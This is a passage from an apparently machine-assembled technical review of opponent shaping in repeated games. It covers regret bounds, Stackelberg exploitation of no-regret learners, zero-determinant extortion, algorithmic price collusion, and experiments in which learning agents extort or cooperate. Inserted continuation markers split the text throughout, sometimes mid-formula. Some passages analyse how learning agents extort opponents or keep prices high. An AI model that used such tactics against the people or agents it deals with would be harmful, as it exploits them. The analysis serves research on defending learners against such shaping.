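The regret bounds that Asadollahi and colleagues prove offer little reassurance, because they concern ordinary regret, which ignores how the opponent would have responded to another weighting. Part of the combined bound also grows like √(hT), where T is the number of rounds and h the number of blocks. With a fixed block length, h is proportional to T, so this part grows linearly with T and the bound doesn't guarantee that regret per round shrinks.

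### Is scalar reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to reduce its hunger still has to perceive, plan, remember where it hid its nuts, and bluff to stop others from stealing them. Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment, so social abilities could arise in the same way. The agents of Weis and colleagues are a small example, since they learned to cooperate from ordinary returns when they faced varied opponents.

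Silver and colleagues make a claim about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing some reward. They distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, according to which a scalar reward can represent every goal. But they also say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, which a scalar reward may not capture. They argue, among other things, that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three actions give payoffs of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), and the agent wants to maximise the product of the two components in each play. The third action is best, but no weighted sum with positive weights selects it. With weights w₁ and w₂, the better of the first two actions scores at least 2(w₁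 + w₂), while the third scores 1.5(w₁ + w₂). But a scalar reward equal to the product does select the third action, so this argument applies only to weighted sums.

An agent with lexicographic preferences might compare accident risk first and consider speed only to break ties. With any finite weight on accidents, a large enough gain in speed would compensate for some extra risk, a trade this agent would never accept. No scalar utility can represent this ordering. But few real decision-makers would accept any loss of speed, however large, for the tiniest reduction in risk.

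Vamplew and colleagues also argue that social intelligence is naturally multi-objective, because an agent must weigh its main goal against its long-term effect on other agents' choices. This is less convincing as an argument against scalar goals, because an agent's total return in the meta-game already includes both. Their point that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium is stronger, although whether one exists depends on the criterion and the utility functions.

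"Scalar reward is not enough" accepts that a scalar reward can account for learning, imitation and the basic use of language, and that an agent with a scalar reward could develop internal objectives of its own, as animals did through evolution. But it argues that designing several objectives directly is more practical, makes priorities easier to change, and is safer than having a powerful agent maximise one number. These are reasons to prefer vector rewards, but they don't prove that scalar rewards can't produce intelligence. The existence of goals that a scalar can't express doesn't prove this either, since an agent might develop the same abilities while pursuing a goal that a scalar can express.

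### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, address the question of goals directly. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They then identify five conditions:

- **Completeness:** The agent can compare any two distributions, even if it is indifferent between them.
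- **Transitivity:** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Continuity:** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** Adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1.

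If and only if a goal meets all five conditions, there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is history h with step t added at the start. The reward for a step then depends only on that step. The first four conditions alone also guarantee a scalar reward, but it may depend on everything that happened earlier.

The product example violates independence when utility is applied to the expected payoff. Its two actions are each worth 0, so under independence a mixture of them should be no better than either one, but the even mixture is worth 4. The table compares this goal with others.

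| Goal | Reward based on the latest step | Reward based on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of components | Yes | Yes |
| Expected utility of each play | Yes | Yes |
| Expected non-linear utility of an episode's total | Not in general | Yes |
| Non-linear utility of the expected payoff | Not in general | Not in general |
| Best average subject to a limit on another average | Not in general | Not in general |
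| Lexicographic preferences | Not in general | Not in general |

Goals with limits on averages can also violate independence. Suppose a player wants the highest average first component, provided that the second averages at least 0. It prefers (1, 0) to (5, −1) because (5, −1) violates the limit. If we mix each evenly with (0, 1), the averages become (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 0). Both mixtures satisfy the limit, so the player now prefers the one containing (5, −1).

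Memory is enough to fix some other cases. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) in which an agent should choose different actions in two situations, but either way of assigning them is fine. The reward has to take the earlier choice into account, because if it depends only on the current situation and action, making both acceptable combinations equally good makes the unacceptable ones just as good.

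They make a similar claim about penalising variance. They attribute the problem in their example to the fifth condition and propose solving it with a richer state. That can work for a particular task, but variance penalties also break independence. Suppose the goal is the average total minus four times its variance. A certain total of 1 is better than a certain total of 0, but an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0. No scalar reward can represent these preferences in general, even with memory.

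Such cases aren't rare, at least for rewards without memory. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study multi-objective goals, risk-sensitive goals and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. They find that memoryless rewards can't express most of the goals in each class.

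## How much shaping can gain, and how a learner can protect itself

When payoffs are single numbers, we can often calculate the most a shaper can earn against a given kind of learner. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff a player gets by committing to the policy that earns it the most when the other player best responds.

### Committing in Game X

In Game X, the column player prefers Right whenever the row player chooses Top less than half the time. While the column player stays at Right, the row player earns 2 + p, where p is its probability of choosing Top, so it does best with p as high as possible while the column player still prefers Right. At p = 0.49 it earns 2.49. At p = 0.5 the column player is indifferent, and the Stackelberg value is 2.5 because it breaks ties in the row player's favour. Always playing Bottom earns the row player 2, and naive learning earns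 it 1, as does LOLA with the column player's true learning rate of 0.1.

The row player doesn't have to announce its commitment, because the column player can learn it from play. But the column player's incentive to play Right gets weaker as p approaches one half. Our column player, which changes q by 0.1 times its gradient, takes 10 episodes to move from Left to Right when p = 0, and 500 when p = 0.49. The row player can save time by playing Bottom until the column player reaches Right, then raising p to 0.49. The column player then gets 0.51 per round, about half of what it gets when both players learn naively, which is 1.

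### Regret, swap regret and memory

How close a shaper can get to this value, or how far beyond it, depends on how the other player learns. Let aₜ and bₜ be the shaper's and the learner's actions in round t, and let u be the learner's payoff. External regret, the ordinary kind discussed earlier, is

max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action that the learner used, instead of the same one throughout:

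max over π of Σₜ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

Here π is a rule such as "replace every Right with Left and change nothing else". External regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller. A learner is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, and no-swap-regret if its swap regret does.

A mean-based learner favours the action that would have given the highest total reward over the whole history. If one action's total is more than γT below another's, the learner plays the lower one with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes each action's probability grow exponentially with its past total.

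### What any no-regret learner concedes

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a shaper can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value V per round against any no-regret learner, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The theorem assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no action has an alternative that is at least as good against everything the shaper might do.

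The shaper stops slightly short of the ideal commitment, so that the response it is trying to induce is strictly best for the learner. Suppose the row player in Game X plays Top 40% of the time for 10,000 rounds, and the column player's regret is at most 100. The column player gets 0.6 from Right and 0.4 from Left, so each round of Left adds 0.2 to its regret, and it can play Left at most 500 times. The row player earns 2.4 in rounds of Right and 0.4 in rounds of Left, so it averages at least 2.3. If it played Top 49% of the time instead, each round of Left would add only 0.02 to the column player's regret. The column player could then play Left up to 5,000 times, and the row player's guaranteed average would fall to 1.49.

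To choose p, the row player has to know the column player's payoffs or discover them through play. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows how to do this by holding a mixed policy until the column player's response settles, then trying another. The method assumes that any response that is ever optimal is optimal for more than a tiny range of the row player's policies.

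The time needed for experiments depends heavily on the learner's memory. After 1,000 rounds of Top, a mean-based column player needs about 1,000 rounds of Bottom before Right looks as good to it as Left. If every experiment has to be as long as all the earlier ones together, twenty experiments take about half a million times as long as the first. Brown and colleagues construct games where finding the Stackelberg policy takes exponentially many rounds against one mean-based learner but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. Learners with low regret over every stretch of play, such as those using online gradient descent, also adapt quickly enough for efficient experiments.

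### When the Stackelberg value is a ceiling

In Game X, the row player can't average more than 2.5 in the long run against any no-regret learner. If the row player chose Top in clearly more than half of the rounds in which the column player chose Right, the column player would have done better by replacing each Right with Left, which amounts to always playing Left. A learner with low external regret can't do much worse than it would have by always playing Left. The row player therefore averages at most about 2.5 in the rounds where the column player chooses Right, and it never earns more than 1 in the others.

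The same argument works in any game where the learner has two actions. Replacing one action with the other means playing the other every round, and the regret from swapping both is the sum of the regrets from the two replacements. Low external regret therefore guarantees low swap regret.

With more actions, the learner needs low swap regret directly. Deng and colleagues group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the action must be close to a best response to the shaper's average behaviour, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by swapping it for another. The shaper could have committed to that average behaviour, so it can't have earned much more than V in the group. The ceiling also holds against any no-regret learner in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, because the learner's guarantee limits the shaper's payoff.

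### Leading a learner astray

A shaper can gain more than V against a mean-based learner with three actions. The game below comes from Deng and colleagues, with a payoff of 0.1 in place of their very small bonus for Top and Left. The shaper chooses the row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper would benefit if the learner answered Bottom with Right. But if the shaper commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the shaper gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, neither Left nor Right gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

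Now suppose the shaper plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far, which is roughly how mean-based learners behave in a long game.

| Rounds | Shaper | Learner | Shaper's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |

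After the first half, Left's total is 50, Right's is 0 and Middle's is −500. Left loses its lead within 50 rounds, but Middle takes the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for 450 rounds, and the shaper averages 0.9 per round.

The learner's external regret is zero, because its total is 0 and no fixed action would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned an extra 1 in each round the learner played Right.

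Deng and colleagues describe the shaper's general problem as steering a point whose coordinates are the totals for the learner's actions. The point's position determines what the learner plays, and each shaper action pushes the point in a particular direction. They leave open whether the best route can be computed at all.

It is easier to calculate the most a shaper could get from *some* no-regret learner. In one four-by-four game, Brown and colleagues find that this maximum is 8/5, compared with a Stackelberg value of 4/3. But the learner that concedes this much is contrived. It follows a schedule of moves agreed with the shaper, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the shaper departs from it too often. In some games, a shaper never gets the maximum from mean-based learners, because they would have to play dominated actions.

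### What low swap regret buys

Low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient for holding the shaper to V in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm can suffer swap regret R over T rounds, a shaper can earn VT + R/2 against it in some game. The proof builds a game tailored to each weakness, with 2^N shaper actions when the learner has N, so an algorithm with high swap regret may still be safe in a particular game.

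This protection slows learning. Good algorithms for external regret keep it to order √(T log N), while the no-swap-regret construction that Mansour and colleagues cite guarantees √(TN log N), which is √N times larger. The construction runs a separate no-regret learner for each action, covering the rounds when that action is played. In the three-action game, the learner for Right would switch to Middle because Middle had a higher payoff.

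A learner with private information needs more protection. For example, a buyer's value for an item may change from round to round, with only the buyer knowing it. Running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value does not stop the seller from earning more than the Stackelberg value. Mansour and colleagues define a stronger notion of regret, based on plans that specify an action for every possible value, and keeping this regret low does stop the seller. Both the regret bound and the running time of their algorithm grow with the number of plans, which is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for three actions and ten values.

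Minimising swap regret may not be in a player's interest, even against an opponent who does it too. In Game X, two no-swap-regret learners end up at Top and Left and earn 1 each, but the row player could earn almost 2.5 by switching to its commitment policy. Brown and colleagues prove that no pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable against such switches unless the players can reach an outcome that gives both their Stackelberg values at once. In almost all games without a Nash equilibrium in unrandomised actions, they can't reach such an outcome. Zero-sum games are an important exception to this instability, because committing gains a player nothing there.

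A player can even earn more with a weaker regret guarantee. In another of their games, a player that uses a no-swap-regret algorithm against a no-swap-regret opponent earns 0 on average. If it instead uses an algorithm that guarantees only low external regret, it never does worse in the long run and may earn as much as 1.

### High prices without threats

Commitment can hurt a third party even when it doesn't hurt the learner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers who repeatedly set prices between 0 and 1. The seller with the lower price makes the sale, and the two split it if their prices are equal. The buyer will pay up to 1 and production costs nothing, so competition should drive prices close to 0.

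Suppose one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. The random seller ignores its competitor's prices, so it can't threaten anyone. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. The random seller makes the sale when its price is below 1/2 and earns 1/8 on average, so the buyer pays 3/8 on average.

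A better choice of random prices raises both payoffs. The shaper can make the probability that its price exceeds p equal to c/p, for every p between c and 1. The learner then earns c at any price in that range. If the shaper tips the balance slightly towards high prices, the learner charges almost 1, and the shaper makes the sale whenever its own price is lower. The shaper earns

∫ from c to 1 of p · (c/p²) dp = c ln(1/c),

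which is highest when c = 1/e. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and the average price is 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figure numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

They also prove that if any shaper earns an average of c per round against a no-regret seller, that seller earns an average of at least about c²/8. To average c, the shaper must charge c/2 or more in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The no-regret seller could therefore have charged c/2 throughout and won at least half of the sales in those rounds.

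If the learner has no swap regret and the shaper keeps to its Stackelberg prices, neither can gain much by changing its algorithm. Earlier work had suggested low swap regret as a test of whether pricing algorithms are competitive, because prices fall when both sellers pass it. In this model, prices also fall when both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms. But if only one seller passes the test, the other can still raise prices by committing to its Stackelberg prices.

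### Penalty kicks and noisy scores

In zero-sum games, a no-regret learner holds the shaper's long-run average payoff to the value of the game, but the shaper's total payoff can still exceed that value times the number of rounds by a growing amount. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, call this excess "strategic surplus" and introduce it with the example of penalty kicks.

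Suppose a kicker earns 1 if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and loses 1 otherwise. The goalkeeper keeps a score for each side, the total that diving there would have earned, and dives left with probability

exp(ηS_L) / [exp(ηS_L) + exp(ηS_R)],

where η is the learning rate. The kicker alternates between left and right. The scores start equal, so the first kick earns 0 on average. It puts left ahead by 1 to −1. With η = 0.1, the goalkeeper then dives left 55% of the time, and the kicker earns about 0.1 by kicking right. The scores are now equal again, and the kicker can repeat the pair. Over 10,000 kicks, this earns a surplus of about 500. If η falls as 1/√t, the surplus is about 99.

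Real goalkeepers have imperfect information about kickers, so Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis add random errors to the scores of a broad family of such learners, and the shaper never sees these errors. They also let the learners' learning rates fall, and they analyse three ways for the shaper to profit.

- **Keeping one mixed policy.** The surplus stays below a constant, however long the game lasts, if the learner abandons inferior actions quickly enough and large errors are rare enough. In the penalty game, mixing evenly earns no surplus at all.
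- **Exploiting where the learner settles.** The surplus grows at least in proportion to 1/η_T, where η_T is the final learning rate. The shaper needs to know the learner's update rule and the schedule for η, and to estimate the learner's average response accurately. Some policy must earn more than the game's value against that response, and 1/η must not jump by ever larger amounts.
- **Exploiting how the learner moves.** Alternating play earns at least in proportion to the sum of the learning rates. The game must leave the learner with tied responses that the shaper can play off against each other. The learner must stay responsive, and the effects of noise and the falling learning rate must change little between neighbouring rounds.

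A shaper can exploit where the learner settles. Suppose left kicks score half the time even when the goalkeeper dives left, kicks away from the dive always score, and right kicks never score against a right dive. If the kicker goes left two thirds of the time, both dives concede a goal with probability 2/3. The goalkeeper has no reason to favour either dive and settles on each half the time. Left kicks then score 75% of the time, so the kicker can gain by adding some extra left kicks. The goalkeeper starts to lean left in response, but as η falls, the same difference in scores moves him less, so the kicker can add more extra left kicks in total.

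Errors that average to zero don't remove these gains, because they don't remove the average response. In the alternating example with η = 0.1, if a coin flip before each dive temporarily adds 3 to one side's score and subtracts 3 from the other's, the kicker's gain per pair falls only from 0.100 to 0.091.

When η falls as t^(−ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1, exploiting where the learner settles earns a surplus of order T^ρ, and alternating usually earns one of order T^(1−ρ). Both are of order √T when ρ = 1/2. Noise reduces the gain from alternating if errors accumulate over time and η falls slowly (ρ below 1/2). The goalkeeper then almost always dives to whichever side the errors favour, and hardly reacts to one kick. In the symmetric penalty game, no sequence of kicks planned without seeing these errors can earn a surplus of more than order √T. With ρ = 1/4 and T = 10,000, this limits the surplus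 to order 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

### Choosing a defence

A learner with only two actions, or one in a constant-sum game, can use any no-regret algorithm to keep a shaper's average payoff from exceeding the Stackelberg value. In other games, it should use a no-swap-regret algorithm if slower learning is acceptable. Hiding which algorithm it uses doesn't protect it from a shaper that commits to a fixed policy, because the same policy works against every no-regret learner.

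A lower learning rate for the goalkeeper reduces the kicker's gain from alternating play. With η = 0.01, the kicker's surplus over 10,000 kicks falls from about 500 to 50, but the goalkeeper also takes ten times as long to react to a kicker who simply prefers one side. Noise also makes the learner's decisions worse, and in many cases the shaper still keeps most of its gain.

None of these algorithms guarantees the learner a good outcome. The column player in Game X can have no swap regret and still earn only 0.51, because it keeps responding to the row player's commitment. If it always played Left, the row player's best reply would be Top and the column player would earn 1, but this only works if the row player adapts.

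### Deep learning agents

The theorems assume a fixed list of actions and a long game in which every round's payoff counts equally. For an agent that learns a policy for a repeated game, it isn't obvious what the actions are. If the actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma are cooperate and defect, defecting earns more in each round whatever the other player does. A no-regret learner can then cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, and no shaper can teach it to reciprocate.

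Defining each action as a policy for a whole episode takes reciprocity into account, but the number of actions then grows very quickly with memory. There are 32 deterministic policies that remember one round and about 2.1 million that remember two, so the factor √N in the swap-regret bound rises from about 6 to about 1,450. The guarantees of Mansour and colleagues also assume that the learner can work out what every alternative would have earned, but a deep learning agent usually sees only the result of the action it took.

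A neural network trained by policy gradient may not even have low external regret. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner earned −2.8 per round against Khan and colleagues' Shaper. Always defecting would have earned it at least −2, so its regret was at least 0.8 per round. Shaper averaged −0.1, but it could not have averaged more than −0.5 if the learner had averaged at least −2. Training against exploiters may help find such weaknesses, but it doesn't guarantee low regret.

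## When both agents shape each other

The learners in the last section tried to limit what a shaper could take from them, but none of them tried to shape it in return. When two shapers meet, each uses the strategies that worked against simpler learners, most importantly extortion.

### Fixing how the gains are split

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. The strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, and they require memory of only the last round.

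Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and call whatever a player earns above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, its surplus. Suppose an extorter wants three times its opponent's surplus:

s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1).

A general formula that Meulemans and colleagues reproduce gives these probabilities as one way to enforce it:

| Last round (extorter's move first) | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × opponent's surplus | Chance of cooperating next |
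|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 0.27 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Each probability is the extorter's last move (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) plus 1/26 of the value in the middle column. Over a long game, these additions must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The middle column therefore averages zero too, so the relation above holds whatever the opponent's policy.

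The opponent can only choose a point on the line:

| Opponent cooperates | Extorter earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A naive learner moves down this table because each step raises its payoff. It ends up earning 1.91, although mutual cooperation would have earned it 3. If it went back to defecting, it would lose 0.91 per round and the extorter would lose 2.73, so a credible refusal might get it better terms. But a naive learner has no theory of mind about its opponent, and Press and Dyson, who compare the situation to an ultimatum game, argue that only a player with one can do better than give in.

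People also often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between people and computer players. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate computer players earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate computer players had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives.

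Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with 1 in place of the 3 in the relation. Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's payoff. For example, a player that cooperates with probabilities 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 after the four outcomes, in the order of the table, holds its opponent to exactly 2 per round. Such a strategy is useless for shaping, because an opponent that always earns 2 has no reason to learn anything.

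### From extortion to cooperation

An extorter gains only if the other player yields. When both players use the policy above, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, so both surpluses are zero and each player earns 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies don't last in an evolving population. In this example, one reason may be that a player who always cooperates earns 1.91 against extorters, while extorters earn 1 from each other.

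Two extorters that are still learning don't have to stay at a payoff of 1 each. Suppose one starts to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection. Any cooperation raises the joint payoff above 2, and the other player's policy leaves the first with a quarter of the surplus. The first player's gradient therefore points towards more cooperation, and so does the other's.

Meulemans and colleagues build a three-step explanation of cooperation on this effect:

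1. A shaper that trains against naive learners learns to extort them.
2. Two such extorters, training against each other, push each other towards cooperation.
3. In a group of naive learners and shapers, both pressures act at once, so agents learn to cooperate without a staged schedule.

The researchers tested the steps in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each policy depended only on the previous round, and the researchers calculated all returns and gradients exactly.

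In the first test, shapers learned to extort naive learners even when they started from pure defection. Zero-determinant extortion policies fitted 64 learned policies well and 64 random ones badly. We shouldn't expect a perfect fit, because a shaper also earns reward while the learner is still adapting, and Press and Dyson's theory doesn't cover that period.

When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative. This helps explain why Lu and colleagues had to start M-FOS agents on naive learners before pairing them with each other. In this second test, each agent follows the ordinary gradient against the other's current policy, without calculating how the other will learn. In effect, each has a policy that makes naive learners cooperate but now updates like a naive learner itself.

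In the third test, over 32 runs, mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups of only shapers kept defecting. The shaper-only result is limited evidence because, with no naive learners to shape, shapers in this simplified setting update just as naive learners do. The experiment with COALA-PG agents is better evidence, because those agents could see a history of many episodes and still failed to cooperate when the researchers removed naive learners from the training pool.

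The analysis also shows how a mixed group escapes defection. For an agent that always defects, the only useful change is to cooperate sometimes after a round in which it defected and its opponent cooperated. This rewards naive learners for cooperating. In eight runs that started close to permanent defection, agents quickly learned to shape naive learners. They took longer to learn to cooperate in the first round, but once they did, cooperation between shapers rose sharply. Tit-for-tat wasn't stable in these groups either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. But the agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

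### Why LOLA agents cooperated

This account explains why two of Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents usually learned to cooperate when playing each other instead of trying to extort each other, even though each calculated how to influence a naive learner.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that the naive learner in LOLA's calculation starts with the other LOLA agent's current parameters. After one or two simulated steps, the learner still behaves much like the real opponent, which resists extortion, so the update pushes towards both extortion and cooperation. After many simulated steps, the learner has given in to extortion and no longer resembles the real opponent, so only the incentive to extort remains.

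If this is right, LOLA agents should earn less when paired with each other if they look further ahead. Over 64 runs, agents that looked ahead a few steps cooperated, while agents that looked ahead many steps earned little. Plain defection could also have caused the low earnings, so the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and had a new naive learner train against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner into cooperating, as the explanation predicts.

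Mixing the ordinary gradient back into the update improved the results of agents with a long look-ahead. The researchers chose the mixture separately for each look-ahead length, from no ordinary gradient at one or two steps to 60% at twenty. The one-step agents also assumed twice the learning rate that the others did. These differences make it hard to say how many steps are too many, but they don't affect the test with the frozen policy.

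In Game X, a longer look-ahead helped the row player because it correctly assumed that the column player was naive. Against another shaper, the same calculation predicts concessions that the opponent won't make.

### Learning within a single game

These mixed groups still need two types of agent, one that updates after every episode and one that watches many episodes before updating. Weis and colleagues found that one ordinary agent can fill both roles. Their agents played the 100-round games described earlier against a mix of learners and random fixed policies, with the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues' analysis.

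During a game, an agent's network weights stay the same but its memory changes. Training against many fixed policies teaches it to work out how its opponent behaves in the early rounds and then play a best response. To its opponent, such an agent looks like a naive learner that adapts quickly within the game. Between games, training changes its weights to increase its return over all 100 rounds, which includes whatever it gained from the opponent's adaptation, so over many games it slowly learns to shape its opponents.

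Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), works like this:

1. Train a network on 200,000 games between random fixed policies to predict the next observation, the next reward and the agent's own next action.
2. In a real game, use the network to simulate 15 rounds after each possible action, and average the rewards to get an estimated value Q̂.
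3. Choose actions with probability proportional to p(a|x)·exp(0.01·Q̂(x, a)), where p is the network's prediction of what the agent would do after history x.
4. After 20,000 games, retrain the network from scratch on all the games so far, and repeat for 30 phases.

When one action looks 10 points better than another, its odds rise by only about 10%, so the policy changes gradually from phase to phase.

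The researchers then tested the links in their explanation separately:

| Training | PPI | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| New agent against random fixed policies | Finds the best response within a game | Same |
| New agent against a frozen agent from the first row | Extorts it, earning about 0.9 per round | Earns about 1.25 per round |
| Two extorters from the second row against each other | Become cooperative | Cooperate at first, but some runs return to defection |
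| Mixed pool from the start | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The second row is weaker evidence of extortion than it looks. The PPI extorter took the larger share but earned 0.9, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter did earn more than 1, but its play was so irregular that Weis and colleagues suspect a complicated adversarial strategy. It may have exploited quirks of one particular network rather than offering a bad deal that any learner would accept.

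Behaviour during mixed training fits the explanation better. Partway through it, both kinds of agent tried to extort other learners early in a game, and cooperation rose later in the same game. The agents mostly defected against fixed policies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

Both PPI and A2C agents fell back into defection when the researchers identified their opponents to them or removed the fixed opponents. To identify opponents, the researchers gave each agent its fixed opponent's exact probabilities of cooperating, or a row of zeros if it faced another learner. The agent could then best-respond to fixed policies without adapting during the game and use a separate policy for other learners, which left nothing for another agent to extort. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, they also initially trained the PPI agents on random actions instead of games between fixed policies.

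With ten runs per condition, this is good evidence that cooperation in this game depended on agents having to infer whom they faced. Labelling the opponents was enough to destroy cooperation, which is a reason for caution because agents outside the laboratory may well know when they are dealing with another learner.

### Agents that predict themselves

PPI is a practical approximation of a more general theory by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, criticizes earlier shaping methods for often assuming that other agents aren't shapers themselves. Without that assumption, there is a regress in which I predict you while you predict me predicting you. Higher-order LOLA had the same problem.

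The proposed solution is an agent that treats itself as part of the world it predicts. It assigns probabilities to many possible "universes", each describing the environment, the other agents and the agent's own behaviour. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the true universe starts with a probability above zero, a condition called a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the truth even when the other agents keep learning.

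That condition is difficult to meet. If I add your best policy to the list of policies I consider possible, my own best policy may change to one that isn't on your list. If you then add that policy, your best policy may change again. The paper proves that idealised agents can avoid this endless revision, because a prediction model exists that can make consistent predictions about agents using the same model.

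Self-prediction can also make an agent cooperate with an opponent that resembles it. Suppose an agent plays the 5, 3, 1, 0 game once and believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability q. Its expected reward is 3q if it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q) if it defects, so cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7. With an exact copy, q is 1. This is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what choosing it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and it recommends defecting because the copy's choice doesn't depend causally on the agent's.

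This kind of cooperation depends on the agents being similar, not on either one shaping the other. It can happen in a single round, before either agent has learned anything.

The framework's agents converge approximately to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent takes the actions it believes are best and its beliefs are accurate about everything that happens. Weis and colleagues prove that PPI agents with perfect predictions reach such an equilibrium. But the definition doesn't restrict beliefs about actions that nobody takes, so two agents that always defect satisfy it if each believes that cooperating would go badly. The theorem therefore can't explain why the trained agents reached cooperation rather than defection.

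### Unequal terms and crashes

Most of the evidence that mutual shaping leads to fair cooperation comes from agents that use the same method and train under the same conditions. Different methods can also reach equal outcomes, as COALA-PG and M-FOS did when they trained together. But M-FOS, when trained with a genetic algorithm, exploited LOLA.

The extortion example shows how unequal payoffs can last. If both extorters adapt, they can reach 3 each. If only one adapts, it earns 1.91 and the other earns 3.73. The adapting agent is then playing its best response, so its own gradient doesn't lead it to resist. The agent that adapts less earns more, and it could simply be the one with the lower learning rate.

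Failed extortion is no worse than mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can do far more harm in Chicken, where each driver loses 100 in a crash. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, and that both get 0 if both swerve. If a driver's opponent goes straight with probability z, swerving earns −z on average and going straight earns 1 − 101z. Swerving is better whenever z is above 1%, so a shaper can train a learner to swerve by almost always going straight.

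If both drivers commit to this policy, they crash. Either driver would lose 99 less by swerving, but whichever gives way first may get stuck in the losing role, so both have a reason to hold out. One crash cancels the gains from 100 successful rounds. LOLA benefited from committing early to going straight against M-FOS only because M-FOS gave way.

### More than two players

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended LOLA and Shaper to games with three to five players. They used four games, each with 100 rounds per episode:

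- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** defecting gains a player 1 point, but every player who cooperates gives each of the others 2.
- **Snowdrift:** one player clearing the snow is enough for everybody, and those who help share the cost.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** everyone gets 5 if enough players each pay 3.
- **Stag Hunt:** a hunt succeeds only if enough players join, and everyone shares the catch, including those who stayed out.

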